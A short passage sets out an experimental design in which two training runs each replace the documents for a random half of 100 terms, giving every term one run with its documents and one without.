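Two training runs could provide the controls for 100 unrelated terms. Researchers would replace the documents for a random half of the terms in the first run and for the other half in the second. Each term would then have one run with its documents and one without, and averaging over the terms would reduce the effect of random differences between runs.
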